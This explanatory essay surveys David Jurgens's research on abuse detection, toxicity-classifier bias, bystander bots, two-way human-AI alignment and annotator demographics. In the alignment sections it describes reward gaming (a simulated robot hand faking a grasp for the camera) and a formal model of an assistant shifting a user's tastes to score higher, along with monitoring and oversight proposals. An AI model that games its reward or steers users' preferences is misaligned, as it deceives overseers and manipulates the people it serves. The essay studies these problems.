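# David Jurgens on two-way human-AI alignment and the social behavior of language models

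## Who David Jurgens is and what he argued about online abuse

David Jurgens is a computational social scientist at the University of Michigan. He analyzes large amounts of text to learn how people treat one another, and he studies how well language software handles the social side of language. The School of Information lists him as an associate professor both there and in electrical engineering and computer science at the College of Engineering.

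Jurgens earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy and political science and a master's in computer science at Washington University in St. Louis, both in 2004, and a doctorate in computer science at UCLA in 2014. He held research posts at Sapienza University of Rome, McGill and Stanford before joining Michigan in August 2017. That year he and seven co-authors published a prize-winning study of police body-camera footage, which found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black members of the public than to white ones. He was one of the four program chairs of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology that drew more than 12,000 submissions. Almost all his research on AI is joint work, often with a student or postdoc as lead author, so he shares its positions with his co-authors.

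A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. An annotator is a person, or a model used in place of one, who labels text, for example as offensive or polite. The ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. Alignment means making an AI system do what people intend or value, without harmful side effects. Jurgens's earlier work on abuse already dealt with software that does what its designers asked but still fails the people it should protect. He and a large group of co-authors later argued that alignment has to work in both directions, with people also learning to understand and question AI.

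### The 2019 paper

*A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill, 2019) is a position paper, with no experiment, for researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. Researchers had mostly built classifiers for overt hate speech and open insults. Jurgens and his coauthors thought this range too narrow because it left out both subtler and more serious abuse.

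Online abuse ranges from rare acts that put people in physical danger to common, quiet abuse. The dangerous acts include posting a victim's phone number as part of a harassment campaign, sending armed police to their door with a false emergency call, and stirring up a mob with invented news. These messages may contain no hateful words, and similar content can be harmless in another context, such as a phone number in a post urging people to call their political representative. The quieter abuse includes condescension, flattering stereotypes, and telling someone that their troubles are not so bad. Sometimes the problem isn't visible in any single message, as with the disparity in police respect, which only appears when many conversations are compared.

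What counts as abuse also depends on the community. "Keep up the weight loss!" is kind in a dieting forum and dangerous in one that promotes anorexia, while rudeness and even slurs can be signs of closeness between friends. Jurgens and colleagues therefore wanted detection that respects local norms. They recognized that some communities have vile norms, citing a Reddit forum devoted to mocking fat people, and proposed working with platform administrators, policy makers, users and moderators. They did not settle whose view should prevail when these groups disagree.

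They argued for prevention because removal comes only after the victim has read the message. Once two people have insulted each other, neither can back down without losing face, so a late intervention may stop the fight without making the conversation civil again. They suggested that software could supply the calming reply a bystander might give, forecast which conversations are about to turn nasty, or tell an author who means no harm that a draft will offend and offer another wording.

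Jurgens and his coauthors meant more by justice than punishing the right people. Drawing on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, they wanted a community to spell out what its members should be able to do, such as express emotion or belong to a group, instead of only adding to its list of bans. In restorative justice, victims and wrongdoers help decide what happens next, which may be a ban or an apology. Procedural justice concerns those who enforce the rules. People comply more readily with an authority they find legitimate, so a detection system has to be able to explain why a post broke a rule.

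Suppose a woman writes in a hobby forum that a colleague keeps belittling her. A man replies that it can't be that bad. She swears at him, he calls her pathetic, and a third member posts her phone number and suggests that people call her. A deletion filter that scores the four replies one at a time removes the insult and quite possibly her swearing. The first reply and the post with her phone number stay up because neither contains an abusive word, even though the phone number is the one that can do her lasting harm.

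Under the 2019 proposal, the man would have seen a prompt before posting, telling him that his reply might come across as dismissive. Had he posted it anyway, a forecasting model might have flagged the thread, and a bystander (human or automated) could have stepped in before anyone swore. The phone number would go to the front of a moderator's queue and would still have to be removed. Afterwards, the moderator would tell the man which rule he had broken, and the woman would have a say in whether he owed her an apology or lost his account. Jurgens and colleagues could cite separate research on several of these parts, but no working system that combined them all.

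### The trouble with detecting more

All of this depends on software that can classify remarks correctly, and a wider definition of abuse gives it more chances to make mistakes. Jurgens and colleagues warned that wrongful removals erode a community's trust in automated moderation. Two years later, Jurgens took part in a study of how uneven classification errors can be.

In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues examined the Perspective API, a commonly used detector that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A prayer for suffering Muslims scored 0.67, but the same prayer scored 0.36 with "people" in place of "muslims". The detector also missed real abuse, giving a common Hindi obscenity a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97.

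To find such errors without starting from an existing list of sensitive words, the researchers took 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they picked out distinctive words that appeared unusually often in tweets the detector scored as toxic. They then substituted each word for "person" in 33 template sentences, ranging from neutral to hostile, and recorded how the score changed. Strong insults raised the score of every sentence. Words like "muslim" and "feminist" raised it most for sentences in the middle of the range, and some local slurs barely changed it.

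To check this against local opinion, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters per country. Indian raters did not find the "muslim" group of words significantly more offensive than the group that had not changed the detector's scores. Nigerian raters did find the corresponding group more offensive. The researchers had not expected this, which is a reason to ask people who live there.

The bias was hard to fix. The team had no access to Perspective's training data, so they trained their own detector on public comments and tried three fixes: deleting every training comment that contained a suspect word, masking the words, and training further on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word. A fair detector should rate a toxic comment without the suspect word as more toxic than a harmless comment with it. On average, theirs did so 88 percent of the time before any fix, 86 percent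 after deletion or masking, and 90 percent after rebalancing. Deletion also cut its F1 score, a measure that penalizes both missed abuse and false alarms, from 0.70 to 0.60. Ghosh and colleagues suspected that the bias came from the underlying general-purpose language model, which had learned it before being trained to detect toxicity. Jurgens's lab, Blablablab, wrote on its news page that common-sense fixes "don't actually change much."

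These are 2021 results for one commercial detector and one small model, and newer systems may make different errors. They matter for the 2019 plan because subtle abuse contains few swear words, so a detector has to rely on weaker cues. In borderline sentences, this detector too often relied on the name of a religion or a nationality. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch condescension could silence people for mentioning their own religion or nationality.

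### Bots that answer insults

A mistaken reply does less harm than a mistaken deletion, which makes the bystander idea attractive. In 2019 Jurgens and colleagues cited an experiment by the political scientist Kevin Munger, in which human-looking Twitter accounts criticized people for using a racist slur and changed those people's behavior over the long term. Jurgens then helped run a trial on Reddit, from November 2019 to April 2020, with a wider range of insults and replies. The preprint *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

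Their software scanned new comments across the site and flagged personal insults. The first time it flagged a user, it randomly assigned them to treatment or control. Treated users got one reply, drawn at random from 35 the team had written, while control users got none. The replies followed seven strategies: apologizing, appreciating, avoiding, compromising, confronting, smoothing things over and posting a meme. One appreciative reply was "I love this sub when we stay friendly", and one confrontational reply was "Why so many insults?" The analysis covers 2,708 treated users and 21,048 controls, with outcomes from the week after the insult.

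On average, the replies had almost no effect. Users who received one were about as likely as the others to insult someone again (the odds ratio was 1.013, where 1 means no difference). The effect on the number of insults depended on the user's past. For someone with no insults in the previous month, a reply raised the expected number by about 6 percent, a multiplier of about 1.06. That multiplier shrank by 1.3 percent for every percentage point of the user's earlier comments that had been insults. A reply therefore starts to reduce the expected number only when insults made up roughly 5 percent of a person's earlier comments. At 20 percent, the predicted number is about 18 percent lower than with no reply. The proportion of comments that were insults did not fall overall, and for frequent insulters it was slightly higher.

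Hemphill and colleagues write in their abstract that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults and that appreciation performed best, but their tables support a narrower claim. Only 269 people received an appreciative reply. Among those who had posted no insults in the previous month, the expected number of insults was 32 percent higher than in the control group, and it fell below the control level only for people above the same mark of about 5 percent. Compromise, which the team advises moderators to avoid, was associated with a 12 percent lower insult count, but also with a higher proportion of insults among frequent insulters. Some of these differences are probably noise, because the study compared seven strategies on several outcomes with a few hundred people in each group. The team also did not set out to test hypotheses about individual strategies.

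The trial's design also has problems. No one in the control group received a neutral reply, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a kind reply from the effect of getting any reply. In testing, 88 percent of the comments the classifier flagged were real insults, but half the test set consisted of insults. Insults are presumably much rarer on ordinary Reddit, so false alarms would make up a larger share of flagged comments there, although the team tried to limit them by requiring an insulting word aimed at "you". The researchers also posted ordinary comments by hand from the bot accounts to give them a history. This makes the bots more convincing as bystanders, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 demand that enforcement be transparent.

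The trial gives no good reason to expect stock replies to make a forum more civil, though it found no clear backlash either. It did not test the more ambitious approach of tailoring each reply to the insult, the people involved and the community.

### From abuse to social context

Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024), with Jurgens as third of four authors, discuss that missing context more broadly in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*. They trace bias, tactless answers and uneven performance across users to one cause: the field has treated language as separate from the people who use it. The essay circulated in 2024 as *The Call for Socially Aware Language Technologies* and appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2025.

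They divide the missing awareness into three layers. Social factors are who is speaking, to whom, in what relationship, under which norms and for what purpose. Interaction covers the exchange itself, including when to reply and when to stay silent. Implication is a system's effect on people and society once it is in use. The weight-loss remark shows why a classifier needs the first layer, since the remark has the same words in both forums. The Reddit bot fell short on the second layer because it could post a polite sentence but could not judge whether the moment was right.

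Yang and colleagues argue that language models are not yet socially aware, for two reasons. First, models do well on many tasks that can be solved from the wording alone but struggle with social signals. This can be tested, and the result can change as models improve; the studies they cite date from 2024 or earlier. Second, even a humanlike answer to a psychological test proves little, because a person's answer comes from a complex inner life and a model's comes from generating likely words. No test result could overcome this objection. Their practical demands follow from the first reason. They call for socially diverse training data, systems that adapt during a conversation and can explain their social reasoning, and tests that involve interaction instead of multiple-choice questions.

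They also choose not to prescribe which moral perspective a model should take, because they expect the answer to vary between countries and languages. But a moderation system has to take one, since it either removes a comment or leaves it up, and the people who supply its ground truth may disagree about which is right.

Outside joint research papers, Jurgens has said little about AI in public, and most of it is brief. In the abstract of his talk *Do Foundation Models have Personalities?*, he wrote that large models, when carefully measured, show "surprisingly limited capabilities" at representing personalities and the views of different groups. In *Building a Blueprint for Better LLMs*, a university feature from the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society, he says he wants AI to support human interaction, not replace it. In an article on his AI course (University of Michigan School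 of Information, 2026), he worries about an education system that depends on one company's tool.

Jurgens's clearest statement on policy is *AI has evolved* (2025), an op-ed in The Hill co-written with the Michigan computer scientist Lu Wang. They complain that models pass standard benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models) and then make embarrassing mistakes in use. They want tests to measure outcomes, so if a chatbot gives legal advice, testers should find out whether the advice is lawful and gets the client what they wanted. They also propose certificates based on tests verified by human experts, and new government agencies to set and enforce the standards, since AI does not fit neatly under any existing agency. Most of their examples are tasks like driving, diagnosis and legal advice, where people can often find out later whether the system was right, which may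 not be possible when a system judges an insult.

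## The argument that people and AI must adapt to each other

A developer who wants an AI system to follow human values has to decide whose values to use, and those values may change as people use the system. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) treat both problems as part of alignment. They want researchers to keep adapting AI to people, as most alignment work already tries to do, and to put equal effort into helping people understand, question and adapt to AI. They call the combination bidirectional, or two-way, alignment.

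Hua Shen, then at Michigan, started and led the project, coded every paper in the review and helped draft every section. Jurgens was one of three "project leading advisors", with Paul Resnick of Michigan and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind. According to the contribution statement, he gave advice throughout, discussed milestones and ideas, and organized several meetings to get feedback from outside audiences. Resnick helped start the project and its research agenda, and Morris helped draft every section, so the framework is not mainly Jurgens's work.

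The 2024 text is a systematic review with 24 authors, and the version in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, has 21. In the later version, *Position*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) use the survey to argue that researchers should state explicitly what they mean by alignment and account for how people and AI change each other. Shen has since continued this work with other collaborators. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) propose a workshop on the idea for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, after similar events at two conferences in 2025. Jurgens is not among the proposal's 11 authors.

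### How the team chose its papers

The search covered conferences in human-computer interaction, natural language processing and machine learning from January 2019 to January 2024, and found 34,213 papers. Filtering titles and abstracts by keyword left 2,136, and inclusion criteria cut those to 411. (The exclusions in the team's flow chart would leave 402, so the other nine presumably came in when the team later added papers to fill gaps.) Thirteen researchers coded the papers. Shen coded all of them and the other 12 each coded a share, so every paper had two readers. Their codes agreed 78 percent of the time, without correcting for agreement by chance. That is good enough for an overview of the field but less reliable for fine comparisons between categories.

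The exclusions matter more. The team left out physical robots, games, emotion and nearly everything that wasn't text. They also left out language-processing papers on specific traditional tasks, including hate speech detection, which excluded much of the research on Jurgens's earlier subject from a review he advised. They searched computing conferences, not journals of education, economics or sociology, so when they report that researchers have neglected a topic, the neglect may be limited to computer science.

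### Which goal, and whose values

The review considers six possible targets for alignment, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Suppose a fundraiser for a small charity asks a writing assistant to make a letter to donors stronger. The assistant could follow her literal instruction, perhaps by adding exclamation marks. It could follow her intention, which is to raise more money. It could follow her revealed preferences, meaning the suggestions she usually accepts, or the preferences she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. It could serve her interests, which include keeping her donors' trust. Or it could follow values, and might then refuse to write a misleading story about a child even if she asked for one and it would raise more money.

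Shen and colleagues choose values as the goal of alignment. On their definition, an aligned system would "do what people morally ought to do, as defined by individuals or society". But an individual and a society can define this differently. Shen and colleagues therefore favor pluralism, in which developers align AI with the varied values of everyone it affects, including people who never use it, instead of looking for one true moral theory. To combine those values fairly, they point to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. But Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, and Shen and colleagues don't say which.

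To describe values consistently, the team used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defined a value as a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations and guides choices. Each person ranks some values above others. Schwartz sorted values into ten broad types, such as security, achievement and benevolence, within four larger groups. The team mapped the values in the papers it reviewed onto this scheme and added a fifth group, usability and human-likeness, for what people want from AI tools. The expanded scheme has 12 types and 69 specific examples. Researchers had largely overlooked some of these values, including loyalty and protecting the environment.

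The fifth group fits awkwardly because Schwartz's values guide a person's life, while usability is a quality of a product. People can also value something in their own lives without wanting it in their software. The review partly acknowledges this when it notes that people may not want an AI system to seek power, which is one of Schwartz's types. The taxonomy works best as a checklist of values that researchers have ignored. For building a system, how people rank the values matters more than the list, since two people who both value honesty and kindness can disagree about a blunt letter. Shen and colleagues warn that training on pooled preferences may give a system the majority's ranking and neglect marginalized groups.

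### Four questions that form a loop

In *Human-AI Alignment*, a NeurIPS tutorial, Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025) divide the framework's four main questions into 11 sub-questions and 27 finer dimensions. Two of the main questions concern fitting AI to people and two concern people's response, and the charity writer faces all four.

The loop starts with identifying which values matter and how people express them. Suppose the assistant's developer asks annotators to rank sample letters, and they prefer warm, polished ones, while the charity writer likes blunt ones. She never fills in a rating form, but she deletes the adjectives from every draft, and the developer could collect those edits as implicit feedback. The developer could also have a model simulate the feedback of people like her, which is cheaper but only useful if the simulation is accurate.

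The next step is to build those values into the assistant. It learns general values in training before release. It can be adapted to her own taste later, through further training on her old letters, a small add-on to the model, or a system prompt asking for short sentences. Someone then has to test the result. If the developer uses an automatic score that rewards warmth, the assistant will score lower the better it suits her.

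The third question is how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI. The writer needs to know that the assistant can produce a convincing statistic about child poverty with no source behind it. An explanation from the system may not help much. The review cites a study by Shen and Huang in which explanations that developers and researchers had thought effective did not help people find AI errors in realistic use. She would do better with an accurate idea of where the assistant tends to fail, so that she knows to check the numbers and not worry about the spelling.

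The last question is how people and societies change what they do. After a year she no longer drafts letters herself, only edits them. Her board may require her to disclose the assistant's help, and donors may notice that a dozen charities now sound alike. The review cites evidence for part of this. In work by Li and colleagues, AI assistance changed how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did. Her edits then feed the next round of training and the loop begins again, except that she has now spent a year reading the assistant's prose.

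In an experiment on generative AI in social media, published in 2026, Møller, Romero, Jurgens and Aiello found that AI tools benefited people writing posts but made the discussion feel inauthentic to readers. Most social media users both read and write, so the same person may welcome AI help with her own comments and dislike the effect of other people using it. A platform that measured success only by how much people wrote would miss the effect on readers. Aligning AI with the user doesn't settle this conflict, because each writer's assistant could already be doing what its user wants.

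### The gaps and the complaint about static research

On the AI side, the review found that most papers collected explicit feedback such as ratings, and few used implicit or simulated feedback. Few let people customize a system while using it, and far more papers used automatic evaluation than evaluation involving people. Researchers in language processing and machine learning mostly train models on ratings and rankings, while researchers in human-computer interaction study sketches, edits and other richer signals that are rarely used in training.

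On the human side, many papers explained individual AI decisions, but few addressed teaching people the general skills they need to use and criticize AI. The effects of AI on society and auditing for different ethical values also got little attention. The choice of venues weakens these findings most, since researchers who study schools or labor markets often publish elsewhere.

These gaps are part of a larger complaint that alignment research often treats its problem as static and one-way. The review's own categories weaken a strong version of this claim, since they include online training from live user feedback, interactive correction, and systems that anticipate a user's needs, each with example papers. Shen and colleagues also quote earlier work warning that AI agents influence people's "underlying intentions and strategies". Their rules excluded games, robots and reinforcement learning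 without human participants, areas where researchers often model two parties reacting to each other.

A narrower version of the complaint is more convincing. When a system learns from the charity writer's edits, its developer usually treats her taste as fixed and tries to discover it. Even a highly interactive version of this approach can ignore the possibility that the system is changing her taste. By 2025 some researchers had modeled this possibility, and Shen's tutorial presents their work.

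The review's assumption that AI lags behind people in many tasks was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. Most of the collaboration studies it found cast AI as a less capable assistant. The review expected this to change, and models now match or beat skilled people at many tasks, including much of programming and mathematics. People can catch a weaker assistant's mistakes because they know the task better than it does, but with a stronger one they need other checks, such as independent tests or a record of how often it has been right. The review suggests interfaces that let users request step-by-step justifications, but a user who can't do the task may not be able to tell a sound justification from a merely plausible one.

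### Three challenges

The most immediate challenge is specifying values. Developers usually train on a stand-in for what they want, such as human approval, and a system can satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand when people watching through a camera judged that it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. Shen and colleagues want interfaces that draw out people's values in conversation, democratic methods for combining them, and algorithms that turn them into a form usable in training.

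One algorithm they suggest shows how hard it is to keep values plural. The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a warm letter and 40 percent a blunt one. The model fits this by scoring the warm letter about 0.41 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40). A system trained only to maximize the score will write warm letters for everyone. The minority's preference narrows the gap between the scores but doesn't change what the system writes, unless the developer fits separate scores for different groups or people.

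The second challenge is for people and AI to change together over time. Developers would need ways to update a system with little data and without undoing its earlier alignment. The review also suggests forecasting how human values might evolve so that AI can adapt in advance. People would need help to check and learn from systems more capable than they are, without losing their jobs or sense of purpose.

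The last and most distant challenge in the review is keeping this mutual change safe, though it no longer looks distant now that people give AI agents long tasks. The review's proposals include breaking an AI system's goals into steps that people can understand and stop, comparing a system's statements to people with its internal activity, and training human supervisors in simulations. It also calls for monitoring software that learns a system's normal behavior and flags departures from it.

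### What it means to align people to AI

Shen and colleagues describe aligning people to AI as understanding, critiquing, collaborating with and adapting to it. Most of the work they place under this heading is about explanations, well-placed trust, teamwork and regulation. They don't make the alarming proposal that people should serve AI's goals, which is what the phrase would mean if it were the exact reverse of aligning AI with people. People can adapt to AI without adopting its goals, just as someone can learn that a colleague exaggerates without starting to exaggerate. The 2025 tutorial uses the softer wording "Align Humans with AI", with nearly the same definition.

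The news page of Jurgens's lab goes further and says that humans align their values with AI too. This may be right as a prediction, and the review also predicts that using AI will change people's values. But it would need a separate defense as a goal, which the review doesn't give. The weak point in the review's own list is "adapting", which could mean that the charity writer starts checking every statistic or that she stops minding that some are false.

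This ambiguity leads to the main objection, which is that a system rewarded for satisfying people can score well by changing what satisfies them, if it is able to. Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, and Shen and colleagues summarize the model in the tutorial. The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard framework in which a system repeatedly observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward. It adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an action. The reward is then $R_\theta(s,a)$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$.

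This example follows the charity writer over two periods, using invented numbers. If the assistant writes the blunt letters she likes, she scores them at 6 in each period. If it keeps offering polished ones, she scores them at 2 in the first period and at 12 in the second, because they have changed her taste.

| What the assistant does | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her present taste | 6 | 6 | 12 |
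| Shifts her taste, judged by her taste at the time | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Shifts her taste, judged by her original taste | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A system that adds up her satisfaction at each moment will shift her taste, because doing so scores 14 and leaving it alone scores 12. By her original standard, shifting it is worse by 8 points. Measuring her satisfaction more accurately would not help, because every score in the table is already correct and the dispute is over which version of her taste to score by.

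A sufficiently shortsighted system would leave her taste alone, but it would also reject some changes that are good for her. If the system counts second-period satisfaction at a fraction $\gamma$ of its value, shifting her taste scores higher only when $2 + 12\gamma > 6 + 6\gamma$, or when $\gamma$ is above two-thirds. The same numbers could describe a good writing course that is dull in the first month and a pleasure afterwards, and a shortsighted system would never offer it. Judging everything by her original taste has the same drawback, since it counts nearly all education as harm. The table omits what separates the course from manipulation, which is whether she knew what was happening, whether she could refuse, and whether she has reasons for her new taste that she could have appreciated before.

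The review comes closest to answering this objection in its second and third challenges. Shen and colleagues recognize that AI influences human values, call for continuous study of that influence, and want people to be able to spot and stop harmful strategies. This is a reason to keep the human side of the framework, since a writer who understands how the assistant affects her is harder to influence without her knowledge. But it doesn't answer the objection, because monitoring could show that her taste had changed, but not whether the change was good. Forecasting values could even make the problem worse, because an assistant that predicts she will come to like polished letters, and starts writing them early, may cause the change it predicted. The safeguards are also aimed mainly at systems that deceive people or seek power, while an assistant could change her taste just by offering the same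 style every day.

*Co-Alignment* (2025), by another group, tries to limit such change directly. It describes a method in which both sides adapt during a joint task, within a "KL budget", a mathematical cap on how far they may adapt. The paper reports a 46 percent improvement in how well the two sides worked together and 23 percent more robustness in unfamiliar conditions. But the people were simulated, so the results show that the method can control drift between two programs but offer little evidence about human tastes. The paper describes the cap as only a technical bound and says that deciding how much AI should influence human thinking needs wider discussion. For the charity writer, a cap would slow learning to write clearly just as much as drifting toward the assistant's most common style.

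## Whose judgments become the labels that train and test AI

The charity writer's assistant favored warm letters because the annotators who ranked the sample letters preferred them. Several people label each text, and the developer merges their labels into a single ground truth. A developer who wants AI to reflect many people's values needs to know who the annotators were and where they disagreed, but datasets often leave this out.

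Suppose ten annotators, eight from group A and two from group B, judge whether a forum comment is offensive. One annotator from group A and both from group B say it is. The majority vote is "not offensive" by 7 to 3, so a model that flags the comment is counted as wrong. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight instead, the share who find it offensive is the average of 12.5 percent and 100 percent, or about 56 percent, and the label becomes "offensive."

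If the ten annotators mirror the forum's readers, 30 percent is the better estimate of how many readers will take offense. The 56 percent figure gives the groups equal weight whatever their size, and it depends heavily on two people. If one of them had clicked the wrong button, it would have been 31 percent. Someone who sees only the final label can't do either calculation or tell that the comment offended everyone asked from group B.

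### What POPQUORN measured

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduces POPQUORN, a dataset built to find out how much an annotator's background matters. Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 annotators through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, using samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. The annotators earned $12 an hour and produced 45,000 annotations. Of these annotators, 262 rated how offensive Reddit comments were and 506 rated how polite work emails were, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 257 rewrote emails to make them more polite, and 459 answered reading-comprehension questions. The two rating tasks are subjective, meaning that competent people can reasonably disagree about the answer.

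Pei and Jurgens used a regression to compare how different people rated the same text, holding their other recorded traits constant. These are some of the gaps it implies, in points on the five-point scale:

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators vs. white annotators | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Ages 60–64 vs. the youngest adults | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Women vs. men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
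| College degree vs. high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |

The widest racial gap was in offensiveness ratings, where Hispanic annotators rated comments 0.59 points lower than Black annotators, though Hispanic annotators supplied few of the labels. Education, which earlier work had mostly ignored, mattered for both politeness and reading comprehension. In reading comprehension, annotators with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with a high school education on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

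The tests probably overstate the statistical significance of the results. The regression adjusted for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being harsher than others, and each annotator rated about 50 comments. If personal harshness accounted for a tenth of the remaining variation, the standard errors would need to be about 2.4 times as large, and the gap of 0.18 points between Black and Asian annotators on offensiveness would no longer be statistically significant.

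The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier dataset, Ruddit. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that most of Ruddit's annotators were white. That may be true, but the number of ratings from each group could also explain the gap. Each comment received fewer than nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US population, most of those come from white people. An average of several ratings is steadier than one person's rating, so it would correlate better with almost any sensible score.

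### Models in place of annotators

Language models now do much of this labeling because they are faster and cheaper than people. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings with the average rating from each demographic group. Jurgens is the last author of the paper, which first circulated in 2023 as *Aligning with Whom?* Nine models, including GPT-4, rated the offensiveness of POPQUORN's comments and the politeness of its emails. On both tasks, their ratings were closer to those of white annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Gender made little difference for offensiveness, but most models' politeness ratings were closer to women's.

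Sun and colleagues then named a group in the question, as in "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" With the group named, GPT-3.5 became better at predicting how offensive Black annotators would find a comment, but GPT-4 did not, and both became worse at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings. Some models often refused to answer, especially when the question was about offensiveness and named a group such as Black people.

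The comparison with white annotators has the same weakness as the Ruddit one, because an average of fewer ratings is noisier and harder for any model to match. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) checked for this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 models on POPQUORN's two rating tasks and on a set of tweets rated for intimacy, comparing each model's probabilities for the five answers with the distribution of a group's ratings. When the prompt didn't mention a group, every chatbot-style model was closest to white annotators and to college-educated ones. The racial ordering held for these models after the researchers corrected for the number of annotators in each group, so noise doesn't explain it.

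Their results for group prompts are worse than Sun's. Asking a chatbot-style model to answer as a Black annotator made its ratings match those of Black annotators less well on average, most clearly on offensiveness. On the five-point scale, Black annotators rated comments about 0.21 points above the overall average, and the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.32. Women's ratings were almost average, but asking the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.16. On politeness, Asian annotators rated emails 0.11 points below average, but asking the models to answer as an Asian annotator raised their ratings by 0.12.

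The prompts mostly raised ratings, whichever group they named. This moved the chatbot-style models further from people's ratings of offensiveness but closer to their ratings of politeness, where the models had started too low. Even on politeness, Occhipinti and colleagues found that the direction matched the group's real difference for only 5 of 11 profiles. Before training to follow instructions, the same models improved for every group, which suggests that the later training causes the harm. All 23 models have at most 70 billion parameters and are well behind today's strongest systems, to which these results may not apply.

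A developer who replaces annotators with one of these models therefore still gets labels that lean toward some groups, and can no longer look up who gave them. Prompting one model to answer as ten people doesn't give ten independent opinions, because the same mistaken assumptions can affect all ten answers. Model labels are safer when the developer has checked them against judgments from the people they are supposed to represent, which requires recruiting at least some of those people.

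### Why a group average says little about one person

Prompting might fail only because the models weren't trained on how background relates to judgment. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), including Jurgens, tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict the label a particular person gave a particular text. They combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. One version of the model received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

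When the test used new texts but annotators the model had already seen, adding the demographic profile improved predictions. Adding the ID number improved them much more, and adding the profile on top of the ID made no substantial difference. When the test used annotators the model had never seen, the profile gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Unlike an ID, a profile should help with new annotators if the model has learned how people with that background tend to judge.

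Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the profiles helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. They found no consistent gain for annotators who shared a common profile. If only one person in the dataset is an Asian man aged 60 to 64 with a graduate degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about Asian men or graduates.

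This is compatible with the gaps in POPQUORN, where ratings of the same comment have an average standard deviation of 0.91 points, about three times the gap between Black and white annotators. If ratings followed a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent with no gap. A gap this size can shift the average over thousands of labels, but it is a poor basis for guessing what one person thinks. Treating a group's average as a member's opinion is an example of the ecological fallacy.

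The study covers only US annotators and four traits, and mainly one model. Other facts about a person may better predict the labels they give. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which annotators' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics. The charity writer's assistant should therefore learn from her edits, not from her age and education.

### Separating careless labels from group disagreement

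Keeping every label has a drawback too, because some disagreement is plain error. Annotators misread, rush, or click the same answer repeatedly to get paid. MACE, a widely used method from 2013 for finding such annotators, assumes that every comment has one true label. On each comment, annotator $j$ is attentive with probability $\theta_j$ and gives the true label, or otherwise "spams", choosing a label according to a personal habit. MACE then estimates the true labels, attention rates and habits that best explain all the labels given. Annotators who often agree with others get a high $\theta_j$, and their labels count for more.

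If the two annotators from group B often differed from the majority, MACE would count their dissent as carelessness. Pei and Jurgens used MACE to drop one of eight annotators from the pilot of their offensiveness task.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) works much like MACE, but assumes that every comment has a separate true label for each group and that an attentive annotator reports their own group's label. It estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' attention rates at the same time, so it can mark someone as careless for disagreeing with their own group but not for disagreeing with the other group.

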